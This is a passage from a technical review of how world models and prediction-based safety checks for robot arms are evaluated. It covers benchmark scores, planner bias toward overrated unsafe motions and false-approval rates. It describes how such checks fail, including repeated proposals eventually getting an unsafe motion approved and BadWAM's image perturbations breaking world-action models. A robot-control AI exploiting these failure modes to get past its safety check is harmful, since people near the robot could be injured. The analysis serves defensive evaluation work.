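High scores are good in the first two columns but a warning in the third, where the task can't be done in the scene as it stands. Kling-v2.6, the best model on ordinary tasks, also shows impossible ones being completed most convincingly, by adding the missing cup or changing what is on the table. The same fault could affect a robot in the cup scene. If somebody asks it to put the cup in a gap that is too narrow, the model may predict a wider gap or a hand a little further away, and the delivery will appear smooth in the prediction the planner uses.

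Kling-v2.6 handled vague wording well but did worse when the arm had to follow a particular route or when something hid the target. A robot needs to handle both situations to get around a person's hand. In preliminary runs, some models made an even more basic error by replacing the robot arm in the picture with a human hand, so the team had to begin every instruction with "use the robotic arm to".

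Image quality scores hardly reflect this loss of realism. Kling-v2.6 scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on image quality in all four columns, while its realism score fell from 0.61 on ordinary instructions to 0.37 on impossible ones. On harmful instructions, HunyuanVideo-1.5 had the highest image quality score (0.84) and the lowest realism score (0.17).

For harmful instructions, raters also scored safety, giving higher scores to videos that avoided or weakened the harmful act. The published breakdown covers two models and apparently only ten instructions of each type. On instructions to attack a person, Kling-v2.6 averaged 2.0 out of 5 and Veo-3.1-Fast averaged 2.6. On instructions to damage things, they averaged 1.3 and 2.3.

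Whether a high score here is good depends on how the video is used. In a world-action model, the video is a plan that the robot then executes, so the model should never generate a video of a robot hitting someone with a racket. But if the video is a forecast of what a candidate action would do, it must show any harm the action would cause, because a safety check that relies on the forecast has no other information. A model that shows the robot waving instead of hitting the person would score well in *RoboTrustBench* and fail in *ICAT*. Developers who train one video model for both uses therefore need opposite behavior from it, and neither benchmark provides a way to reconcile the two requirements.

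Both teams also tried language models as judges in place of people. In *RoboTrustBench*, GPT-5.4 ranked the video models roughly as people did but scored them more generously, particularly on fine physical detail. In *ICAT*, an automatic first screening lowered every system's score by up to 0.11, which is more than the gap between the top two systems. A newer judge came within 0.04 but still agreed only moderately with people about how an accident ends, so human raters are still needed to judge hazards.

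### Convincing videos and usable motion

People usually justify scoring video by arguing that better-looking predictions are better predictions. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to examine this argument. Its benchmark, WoW-World-Eval, has 609 robot scenes and 22 metrics covering video quality, understanding of the instruction, physical laws and planning. Fifteen experts rated more than 1,200 real and generated videos. The benchmark's overall score correlated with their ratings at 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

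Some of that agreement is built in, because the experts rated the same four qualities that the benchmark scores, and one of its judging models was trained on human ratings. In a separate test, 13 people tried to tell real videos from generated ones. The overall score correlated less well with how often they mistook a model's videos for real ones (0.68), while video quality alone correlated better (0.87). The 0.87 is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that standard video-quality scores agree poorly with human judgement of robot videos.

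A generated video that looks real to people may still be too inaccurate to guide a robot. To test this, Fan and colleagues fed the videos to an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the motor commands needed to produce the robot's motion in a video. A real robot then carried out the commands on nine tasks.

| Model | Video quality (0–100) | Overall score (0–100) | Success on the real robot (%) |
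|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 56.1 | 52.6 | 2.5 |
| WoW-wan | 55.4 | 47.7 | 40.7 |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 54.1 | 50.7 | 18.5 |
| Kling | 53.2 | 37.9 | 9.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 8.6 |
| Wan2.1 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 39.1 | 41.9 | 0 |
| CogVideoX | 38.5 | 40.1 | 0 |

Hailuo has the best video quality and the best overall score, but its videos led to a successful motion in only about one attempt in forty. WoW-wan's videos look no better but worked 16 times as often, probably because the model had trained on robot data. Fan and colleagues write that success on the real robot correlates with their scores. Across the eight models in the table, the correlation with the overall score is about 0.37, which is indistinguishable from zero for so few models. The correlation with video quality is about 0.64, mainly because the three models with the worst video quality all failed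 completely. Poor video seems to rule out usable motion, but good video is only weak evidence that the motion will work.

Two details of the scoring matter for safety. Kling has the best score of all for physical laws, 68 out of 100, and almost the worst possible for carrying out the instruction. In the paper's example its video simply stays still. A still scene breaks no law of physics, so this measure needs the same correction as a safety rate that credits a robot for never reaching the cup. (Kling also had the third-highest success rate on the real robot, which is odd for a model that ignores instructions, so its instruction scores may be unreliable.)

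The benchmark's measures of how closely a predicted path follows the real one include dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes the two paths in time until they match as well as possible. This is a fair way to check whether the arm took the same route, but it doesn't penalize an arm that reaches the same place half a second early. At 0.8 m/s, the arm travels 0.40 m in that time, which is the whole clearance in the cup scene.

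Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *When World Models Dream Wrong* that altered scene conditions left the quality of generated driving videos largely intact but made open-loop planning about 20% worse.

### From prediction scores to safe behaviour

Baraldi and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a world model's predictions by whether they keep people and surroundings safe, as well as by whether they get the task done. A prediction score can support a claim about safety under fairly strict conditions. If the predicted clearance is never wrong by more than $E$, then at every moment

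$$d_{\text{true}}(t) \ge d_{\text{predicted}}(t) - E.$$

With the 115 mm error from the earlier example, a robot that must stay 50 mm from the hand can accept only motions with a predicted clearance of at least 165 mm. This guarantee holds only if $E$ covers errors in both the estimated present and the prediction for the motion that the robot executes. An average error over recorded test motions doesn't establish that, partly because a planner tends to choose motions whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones.

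A world model can score well even if the planner or its scoring rule is flawed, and a robot with a mediocre model can be quite safe if it moves slowly and keeps a wide safety margin.

Each study in this section covers part of the chain from error to injury. *ICAT* and *RoboTrustBench* score videos that no robot acted on. The mapping study plans a path but doesn't drive it. *WoW-World-Eval* moves a real arm but records whether the task succeeded, not what the arm touched on the way. None of these studies reports the probability that a robot with a given prediction score will hurt someone. The same caution applies to using learned models to test other robots, since a simulator that doesn't produce accidents will pass almost any robot.

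A bad score on the hazard in question is more informative than a good one. If a model never shows burning oil in hundreds of cases where an accident should have happened, a safety check that relies on its videos can't protect a cook, even if the arm moves slowly. The same model might still be good enough for stacking empty boxes in a fenced-off warehouse, where there are fewer hazards and an engineer can test its predicted clearances directly.

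## How an unsafe action gets chosen

A planner acts on the rollout with the best score out of hundreds, so the accuracy of that rollout matters more than the model's average accuracy. A rollout can score well because the motion is good or because the model overrates it. Wang and colleagues argue that good prediction doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, partly because planners tend to choose overrated actions and partly because errors grow over a rollout.

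### How a planner scores and ranks futures

TD-MPC2 ranks futures by predicted reward alone. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a predicted safety cost to DreamerV3 and built a planner that uses it. At every decision, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution.
2. The world model rolls out each sequence and predicts its reward and safety cost.
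3. The planner scales the predicted cost up from 15 steps to a whole episode and accepts the sequence if the result is within a budget.
4. If enough sequences pass, the planner ranks those by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It moves the distribution towards the top few sequences and starts again. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distribution and executes the first action.

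The budget for tasks with camera images is 2 per 1,000-step episode, so a 15-step sequence passes only if its predicted costs add up to less than about 0.03. The developers set the budget above zero because the cost model can output a small positive number even when the robot is completely safe, so a budget of zero might reject every sequence.

In the cup scene, step 3 should remove the motions that hit the hand, and step 4 picks the best delivery among the rest. If step 3 misses a dangerous motion, step 4 judges it on reward alone, and a shortcut past someone's fingers tends to have a high reward. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) found in *TRAP* that a few top-scoring futures largely determine the choice, so small changes in their order can change behaviour.

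### Why the winner looks safer than it is

Suppose a planner compares 100 motions that all pass a person's hand at the same true distance, 5 cm. The predicted clearances are right on average, but each has its own normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The planner picks the motion with the largest predicted clearance, and because the true clearances are all equal, this is the motion whose clearance is most overestimated.

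For $n$ independent errors, measured in standard deviations, the expected value of the largest is

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx.$$

$\varphi(x)$ is the normal density at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other errors are smaller than $x$. The result is 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The chosen motion therefore has a predicted clearance of about 10 cm with 100 candidates and 11.5 cm with 1,000, but its true clearance is 5 cm in both cases. An evaluator who tested the model on randomly chosen motions would find no bias.

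Real candidates differ in safety, so part of the winner's advantage is genuine. If the true clearances also vary normally, with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the genuine share is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 2$ cm and an average clearance of 5 cm, the motion with the largest predicted clearance among 100 candidates has an expected clearance of 12.1 cm according to the model and 8.5 cm in truth. With 1,000 candidates, these values rise to 14.2 cm and 9.6 cm. A longer search finds a safer motion here, but it also widens the gap between predicted and true clearance.

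A longer search can also make a collision more likely if the model is much less accurate for some motions than for others. Suppose 99% of the candidates are familiar motions with a true clearance of 8 cm, which the model predicts with an error of 1 cm (one standard deviation). The other 1% are unfamiliar motions that would hit the hand, and the error for these is 6 cm. With 100 candidates, the planner picks a collision in about 4% of decisions. With 1,000 it does so in 27%, and with 10,000 in 91%, because a larger search is more likely to include an unfamiliar motion whose clearance the model greatly overestimates.

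### When the errors are not independent

All the candidates in one decision start from the same state estimate and go through the same model, so their errors are partly shared. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, the winner looks too safe by

$$m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With 100 candidates and $\rho = 0.75$, this is 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.5. The shared part raises or lowers every prediction equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it remains in the predictions, as the example of the misplaced hand showed.

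Resampling also breaks the assumption that errors are independent. SafeDreamer's planner evaluates 3,000 sequences per decision, but after the first round it samples near the sequences the model rated highly in the previous round. Similar sequences have similar errors, so the planner has fewer than 3,000 independent chances to find a mistake. However, each round also moves the search further towards highly rated sequences, so the planner can reach an error that random sampling would almost never find. The figures of 2.5 and 3.2 are therefore best read as an illustration of the effect, not as a correction to subtract from a real planner's predictions.

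Systems that use the world model only for training, such as DreamerV3, face the same problem because training repeatedly adjusts the policy towards higher imagined reward. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can keep biases from imagined experience after it stops using the model.

### Measuring the choice

To tell whether the planner chose badly, an evaluator needs to know what the result of each candidate motion would have been. A simulator can show this by running every candidate from the same starting state. On a physical robot, the evaluator normally learns only the result of the executed motion.

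In the following invented example, the cost is the number of time steps the arm spends within 10 cm of the hand. The planner picks the motion with the highest reward among those with a predicted cost of at most 2. The model predicts the rewards correctly.

| Motion | Predicted cost | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the fingertips | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Tight curve | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| High over the hand | 5 | 1 | 8 |
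| Wide curve | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Across the knuckles | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Stop halfway | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The planner takes the cup straight past the fingertips, at a true cost of 6. Four measures describe what went wrong.

The unsafe-future acceptance rate is the share of candidates with a true cost above the budget $b$ that the planner accepts:

$$\text{UFA} = \frac{\#\{i : C_i > b \text{ and } i \text{ accepted}\}}{\#\{i : C_i > b\}}.$$

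The planner accepts two of the three unsafe motions, a rate of 67%. The evaluator should also check whether the predicted future of each accepted motion showed the danger. If it did, the scoring rule or the budget is at fault. Here it didn't, so the prediction is at fault.

A planner can often choose unsafe motions even if it rarely mistakes one for safe. Suppose it picks the fastest motion it accepts as safe. If 100 candidate motions would hit a person's hand, each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly accepted, and all of them are faster than any safe motion, the planner will pick an unsafe motion in about 87% of decisions.

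The rank of the safest adequate candidate shows whether the planner ranked a less safe option above it. A candidate is adequate if it completes the task, which excludes stopping halfway. The safest adequate motion is the wide curve, which the planner ranked third. If no candidate is both safe and adequate, a better ranking wouldn't help because the planner didn't generate a suitable motion, so the evaluator should count such decisions separately.

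The cost gap for the chosen motion $i^*$ is its true cost minus its predicted cost:

$$G = C_{i^*} - \hat C_{i^*}.$$

The gap is 6 for the chosen motion, while the average over all six motions is about 0.8. The difference measures how strongly the planner favours motions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

The extra cost compares the planner with an identical one that uses the true dynamics:

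$$C_{\text{extra}} = C(\text{path chosen with learned model}) - C(\text{path chosen with true dynamics}).$$

With the true costs, the planner would go high over the hand, at a cost of 1, so the extra cost is 5. It wouldn't take the wide curve, because the budget lets it trade a little safety for reward.

A robot with an extra cost of zero can still be unsafe, because the planner with the true dynamics may be unsafe too. Huang, Ji and colleagues tested such a planner, which used the simulator itself in place of a learned model and compared 150 sequences per round. It struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short horizon and to the lack of a cost critic, a learned estimate of the costs that come after the horizon. A horizon of 15 steps at 25 steps per second covers 0.6 s, in which a car at 14 m/s travels 8.4 m. With the reaction time and brakes of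 the earlier driving example, the car needs about 17 m to stop, so it would predict a collision too late to avoid it by braking.

### Penalties for uncertainty

One remedy makes the planner distrust predictions about unfamiliar situations. MOPO, a method from 2020, trains a policy in a world model learned from a fixed set of recordings and reduces the predicted reward $\hat r$ wherever the model is uncertain:

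$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

The uncertainty $u$ comes from several models trained on the same data, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The resulting policy has a lower predicted reward but stays closer to situations that the recordings cover. But MOPO doesn't include a safety cost. If the recordings contain many collisions, the models may predict another one with little uncertainty, and the penalty will be small.

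CAP, a 2022 method whose name stands for conservative and adaptive penalty, adds the uncertainty to the predicted safety cost instead:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a).$$

It raises $\kappa$ when costs in the real environment exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below. This corrects a penalty that was too weak, but only after the robot has incurred the costs, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so near a person.

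In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar motions, the planner can apply such a penalty by subtracting one or two standard deviations of each motion's error from its predicted clearance. The table gives the share of decisions in which the planner then picks a collision.

| Candidates | No penalty | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
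| 1,000 | 27% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 22% | 1.4% |

The penalty also makes the planner reject good motions. Suppose 1 of 1,000 candidates is an unfamiliar motion with a true clearance of 15 cm, and the rest are familiar motions with a true clearance of 8 cm. The planner picks the better motion 73% of the time without a penalty, but only 15% of the time if it subtracts two standard deviations.

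Penalizing uncertainty only works if the uncertainty is estimated well. If the estimated error were 1 cm for every motion, the penalty would lower every predicted score equally and leave the ranking unchanged, so the planner would choose a collision as often as it did without the penalty. Models trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction, for example when a person wears gloves and nobody in the recordings did.

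### Cost budgets in imagination

SafeDreamer limits the predicted cost directly. Besides the planner described above, Huang, Ji and colleagues built a version that trains a policy in imagination and doesn't search at run time. Its training maximises

$$J^R - \lambda\,(J^C - b),$$

where $J^R$ is the predicted reward, $J^C$ the predicted cost and $b$ the budget. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the predicted cost is over budget and falls when it is under. The table shows the results for this version on three simulated driving tasks.

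| Task | System | Result on the task | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | Reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | Reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | Reward 32.2 | 56.4 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | Reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with a fixed penalty | Arrives in 72% of episodes | 14.1 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | Arrives in 100% of episodes | 2.2 |

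In Car-Racing, where each step with a skidding wheel adds 1 to the cost, the budget removed almost all the skidding and lowered the reward by 1.5%. In FormulaOne, where the car has to avoid barriers and fences, it lowered the cost by 99% and the reward by 21%. In MetaDrive, each step in which the car collides or leaves the road adds 1 to the cost. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all 10 test episodes but averaged 2.2 such steps per episode. It was tested on the same road it was trained on.

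LAMBDA is a better comparison for SafeDreamer than DreamerV3, which has no safety objective. LAMBDA is an earlier system that, like SafeDreamer, trains in imagination under a limit on safety cost. Across five navigation tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less safety cost. Each evaluation averaged 10 episodes, which is enough to show a large drop in the average but not to rule out rare accidents.

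The better choice between planning at run time and training a policy depended on the task. The planner earned more reward among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements as they happened. In a box-pushing task, the trained policy learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, a technique the planner had difficulty finding.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a cost budget to a vision-language-action model, a policy that controls a robot arm without planning at run time but trains inside a video world model. In each round of training, the policy produces 16 action sequences from the same starting scene. One network scores the predicted frames for task progress. For each step, a second network, the safety head, estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the sequence's cost. Training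 then favours sequences with more progress and lower cost than the others in the group, and adjusts the weight on cost according to the budget.

The developers compared SafeDojo with other methods on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the object to be moved. All the methods build on the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The last two columns are averages of the published results for each task.

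| Method | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) | Episodes without collision (%) | Steps in contact per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no further training | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 18.2 |
| WMPO: world model, no safety cost | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 15.4 |
| WoVR: world model, no safety cost | 50.6 | 37.6 | 59.5 | 20.2 |
| SafeVLA: safety cost, no world model | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 16.1 |
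| AEGIS: filter that corrects actions | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 10.8 |
| SafeDojo: world model and safety cost | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 10.6 |

SafeDojo has the highest safe success rate, mostly because it completes more tasks. Its share of collision-free episodes is only 1.5 percentage points above SafeVLA's, a difference that could easily be chance. AEGIS avoids collisions most often and completes the fewest tasks. SafeDojo's clearest safety gain is that it spends about a third less time in contact than WMPO or SafeVLA.

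The policy then faced obstacles in positions absent from its training, farther from the object but on the arm's path. SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73.8% of these episodes, compared with 74.3% for WoVR, which has no safety cost, and 75.9% for SafeVLA. Its safe success rate was 49.6%, about the same as SafeVLA's 49.5%. SafeDojo's collision avoidance apparently carries over only partly to new layouts.

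The results on a physical arm are more favourable. Each method had 10 trials on each of five tasks, with a box in the arm's way. SafeDojo completed 38 of its 50 trials and touched the box in 3 of those. SafeVLA completed 20 and touched it in 2. WoVR completed 33 but touched it in 22 of them, so it would rank above SafeVLA on task success alone. Ten trials per task are few, as the developers acknowledge, but the gap in safe successes is too large to be chance.

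The budget may have had little influence by the end of training. The developers selected a saved version of the policy with a predicted cost of 0.101, well under the budget of 0.2. With the cost that far under budget, the update rule lowers the weight on safety by about 0.005 per update. At that rate, the starting weight of 0.2 would reach zero after about 40 updates, and training lasts between 20 and 100. The robot still collided in more than a quarter of simulated episodes. The predicted cost is not a collision rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the developers write that staying under the budget in imagination doesn't establish that the constraint holds in deployment.

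In a test on a single task, the starting weight on safety made more difference than the safety head. When the developers removed the safety head, safe success fell from 48% to 38%. When they varied the starting weight between 0.1 and 0.6, safe success ranged from 26% to 58% and was highest at 0.2. They used 0.2 for their main results, which include this task, so the task's published score reflects the best of the weights they tried and is probably a little optimistic.

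The SafeDreamer and SafeDojo experiments don't include MOPO or CAP, so they can't show whether a penalty or a budget reduces reward less for the same level of safety. SafeDojo's safety labels record only whether the arm touched something, not how hard it hit or how close it came.

### When the commands don't match the imagined future

A world-action model such as DreamZero may not rank candidate actions. An unsafe action can then come from a mismatch between the model's predicted video and its commands. For example, the video might show the cup stopping 8 cm from the hand while the commands would carry it 12 cm further.

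To measure agreement, an evaluator can execute the commands in a simulator and compare the resulting positions $x_h$ with the positions $\hat x_h$ in the imagined future:

$$\text{mismatch} = \max_h \lVert x_h - \hat x_h \rVert.$$

In this example the mismatch is 12 cm. However, the cup would also end up in a different place if it slipped out of the gripper, even if the commands matched the video perfectly. The evaluator should therefore compare the arm's motion first, since it depends mostly on the commands. Another option is to infer commands from the imagined video with an inverse dynamics model, as Fan and colleagues did, and compare them with the commands the robot received. The inverse dynamics model also makes errors, so the evaluator needs to test it on real videos with known commands.

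Two further measures show how sensitive the outputs are to a change in the camera image. The evaluator runs the model on the original image and on the changed one, then compares the two sets of commands, $a$ and $a'$, and the two imagined futures, $v$ and $v'$:

$$\text{action shift} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert a'_h - a_h\rVert, \qquad \text{future shift} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(v'_k, v_k).$$

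$H$ is the number of commands, $K$ is the number of predicted frames, and $d$ is a distance between frames. The two shifts have different units, so you can't tell whether an action shift of 2 is a larger change than a future shift of 10. Dividing each shift by its usual value for two ordinary photographs of an unchanged scene makes them easier to compare.

Neither shift directly measures whether the commands match the video. Both shifts could be zero even if the commands and the video didn't match in the first place. The action shift also ignores direction, so a change that moves the arm 5 cm away from the hand counts the same as one that moves it 5 cm closer.

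Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, measured task success and the shifts in actions and imagined futures for world-action models in simulation. They tested one model that predicts the future and the actions jointly, on a benchmark of 40 tasks with 20 trials each. Random noise in the camera images was enough to cut its success rate from 98.1% to 71.0%. A second model, which imagines the future first and then derives the actions from it, dropped from 98.4% to 75.2%. Actions can also change enough to fail the task while the imagined future changes less, although the difference was modest. Two sets of altered images caused about as many failures, with average future shifts of 13.0 and 14.0.

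These experiments measured task failure, not physical harm. Li, Yang and Wang avoided physical robots because they couldn't predict how severe the resulting collisions or dropped objects might be. To measure how much danger the noise adds, an evaluator would have to repeat the trials with and without it and record clearance, speed and contact force along each executed path.

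## Testing a safety check that relies on predictions

A predictive safety check turns the predicted outcome of a motion into a risk score and approves the motion if the score is below a threshold. If it blocks the motion, the robot retreats, stops or hands control to a backup policy. (SafeDreamer's cost budget does a similar job earlier, while the planner is still comparing candidates.)

The check inherits every error in the state estimate and the rollout, so an evaluator needs to know how common false approvals are.

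### Two rates with one name

Suppose a check judges 1,000 candidate actions. By whatever measure of the executed path the evaluator has chosen, 50 of them would be unsafe. The check catches 94% of the unsafe actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. On average, the verdicts and true outcomes are:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3 | 902.5 | 905.5 |
| Blocked | 47 | 47.5 | 94.5 |
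| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how often an action is "predicted-safe-but-actually-unsafe". That name fits two rates, which have the same numerator:

$$\frac{\text{unsafe and approved}}{\text{all unsafe}} = \frac{3}{50} = 6\%, \qquad \frac{\text{unsafe and approved}}{\text{all approved}} = \frac{3}{905.5} \approx 0.33\%.$$

The share of unsafe actions that the check approves measures how well it detects danger. How far the person at the table can rely on an approval depends on a different rate, the share of approved actions that are unsafe. If that rate is 0.33%, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 independent approvals is about 28%. A robot that requests approval once a second can reach 100 approvals in under two minutes.

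The share of approved actions that are unsafe also depends on how many unsafe actions the robot proposes. If a share $\pi$ of proposals is unsafe, the check misses a share $m$ of those, and it blocks a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If a check approves 6% of unsafe proposals ($m$) and rejects 5% of safe ones ($f$), the share of approved proposals that are unsafe depends on $\pi$, the share of all proposals that are unsafe. It is about 4.9% when $\pi$ is 45%, and about 0.006% (1 in 16,000) when $\pi$ is 0.1%. Hazards are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary work, so an evaluator can't apply the rate from a test set to ordinary work without correcting for $\pi$.

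### What a blocked action would have done

A robot doesn't execute the actions its safety check blocks, so an ordinary log doesn't show whether those actions would have been unsafe. The log can be used to calculate the share of approved actions that were unsafe, but not the share of unsafe actions that were approved or the false alarm rate.

A simulator can also run the blocked actions from a saved state. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) labelled most of their data this way, based on events the simulator recorded, such as a contact or a falling object.

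A physical scene is harder to restore than a simulated one. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) replayed 50 recorded attempts to pull a block from a wooden tower, this time with a safety check switched on. All 50 had originally ended in a collapse. The recordings show what happens without the check if the researchers rebuild the tower accurately enough for the same commands to topple it again.

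*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes a way to label blocked actions on a real robot without restoring anything. The check predicts, half a second before the gripper closes, whether the grasp will fail. When it would have blocked a grasp, the robot paused for 5 seconds with the gripper open and then carried out the rest of the same chunk. The team ran 50 trials on each of four objects. The last column of the table is based on counts worked out from the published rates.

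| Object | Failed grasps caught (%) | Good grasps blocked (%) | Approved grasps that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88 | 8 | 12 |
| Box | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Pencil | 86 | 11 | 11 |
| Towel | 76 | 4 | 20 |

The last column is much higher than 0.33% because nearly half of the grasps failed. Each object had 50 trials. The zero for the box means there were no misses in 22 failures, so a true miss rate of 10% is still plausible.

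This method works only for harm the evaluator is willing to let happen. A missed pencil is acceptable, but testing the cup scene would require an instrumented dummy hand. The pause could also change the result if anything in the scene moves during those 5 seconds.

### How early the warning comes

A check can predict a collision correctly and still be too late. If the arm moves at speed $v$, takes $t_r$ seconds to react and brakes at rate $b$, a warning is useful only if it comes at least

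$$t_r + \frac{v}{2b}$$

seconds before the arm would reach a stationary hand at constant speed. In the running example (0.8 m/s, 0.2 s, 2 m/s²) this is 0.4 s, so a warning half a second ahead is just early enough. At 1.6 m/s the arm needs 0.6 s and hits the hand.

The evaluator should therefore count a hazard as caught only if the warning leaves enough time to avoid it. If 10 of the 47 correct blocks in the first table came too late, the check would detect 94% of the hazards but prevent at most 74%. Computing time is part of $t_r$. ContactGuard takes about 22 ms to produce each result, within the 33 ms between its robot's commands.

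### Calibration

Some checks output a probability, such as a 1% risk of contact. They are well calibrated if about 1% of the actions with that score do lead to contact. To measure this, an evaluator groups actions with similar scores and compares the average predicted risk $\bar p_k$ in each group with the observed frequency $f_k$. The expected calibration error weights the differences by the number of actions $n_k$ in each group:

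$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_k - f_k \rvert.$$

Here are invented results for a second check, again with 1,000 actions of which 50 are unsafe:

| Predicted risk | Actions | Unsafe | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The overall calibration error is only 1.3 percentage points. But if the robot executes only the actions in the top row, the actual risk is twice the predicted risk, and the check has approved 18 of the 50 unsafe actions. Because the check approves only actions with low predicted risk, an evaluator should report the calibration error for those actions separately.

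Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold, and it works even if the scores aren't probabilities. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe it for the kind of check discussed here. The evaluator collects $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, computes their risk scores, and sorts them from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share $\delta$ of unsafe actions, the threshold is the score in position

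$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 99 recorded unsafe actions and an allowed miss rate of $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5%. The rule needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded unsafe actions, so an allowed miss rate of 0.1% requires 999.

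This guarantee has important limits for a kitchen robot. It holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and only if the hazards the robot will meet resemble the recorded ones. It also does not limit false alarms. A check that assigned scores at random would satisfy the 5% bound by blocking about 95% of everything it checked. Blocking also helps only if the backup is safe, which Mootz and colleagues have to assume separately.

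Mootz and colleagues also show why even a carefully trained check may have to block safe actions. If the world model's compressed code omits the position of a hand, a check that uses this code can't distinguish a motion that misses the fingers from one that hits them. To measure this problem, they group recorded actions with similar codes and similar commands, then compute the share of safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one. A check that gives the same verdict to every action in a group must block at least this share of the safe actions to avoid approving any of the recorded unsafe ones. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels gave the lowest share and the fewest false alarms.

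### False blocks and stalled tasks

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each decision, and a task involves many decisions. If delivering the cup takes 20 chunks and the errors are independent, 64% of harmless deliveries will be falsely blocked at least once. Depending on the robot, a false block might only delay the delivery by a second, or the robot might propose the same motion again, be blocked again and never deliver the cup. The evaluator should record how many blocked episodes still finish, and how much longer they take.

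A robot may also get an unsafe motion approved by proposing motions repeatedly. Suppose the hand is so close to the plate that every motion the policy proposes is unsafe. If the check has a 6% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, the chance that it approves an unsafe motion within 12 attempts is more than 50%. WAtcher stops its simulated robots after three blocks in a row, which would limit the chance to about 17%. Errors in one scene are rarely independent, so the true chance could be much lower, or close to 100% if the check misses that hazard every time.

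### WAtcher

WAtcher is a world-action model with 1 billion parameters and a safety check called Safe-Guard. It proposes commands in chunks of 16. Its video part can also predict the images that would follow from a fixed chunk, so the robot can preview a chunk before executing it, as a planner would.

Safe-Guard is a small separate network with 1.7 million parameters. It reads the current camera views, the predicted images, the robot's state and the commands. It outputs a risk score for each command and one for the whole chunk, and the highest score determines whether it blocks the chunk. If it does, the robot moves back towards an earlier position and the model proposes a new chunk. The check adds 32 ms to a decision that otherwise takes 92 ms.

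To train it, Shan and colleagues altered recorded expert motions so that some would end badly, and collected 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. The hazards include unintended contact, objects that slip or fall, and dangers such as a knife touching a person's hand. A failed task alone doesn't count as a hazard. Two people checked 300 random labels and agreed with 95.7% of them, so a few percent of any detector's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

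The team tested several detectors on 1,352 new examples, 613 of them hazardous. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe actions approved, so guessing scores 50%. For the trained detectors, balanced accuracy is averaged over three training runs, but the other two columns come from one run.

| Detector | Hazards caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
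|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric collision check | 48.3 | 3.9 | 72.2 |
| Small network, no images | 70.3 | 21.0 | 74.4 |
| Check modelled on ContactGuard | 86.1 | 10.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the same data | 88.3 | 9.3 | 89.4 |
| Safe-Guard | 92.5 | 8.1 | 92.1 |

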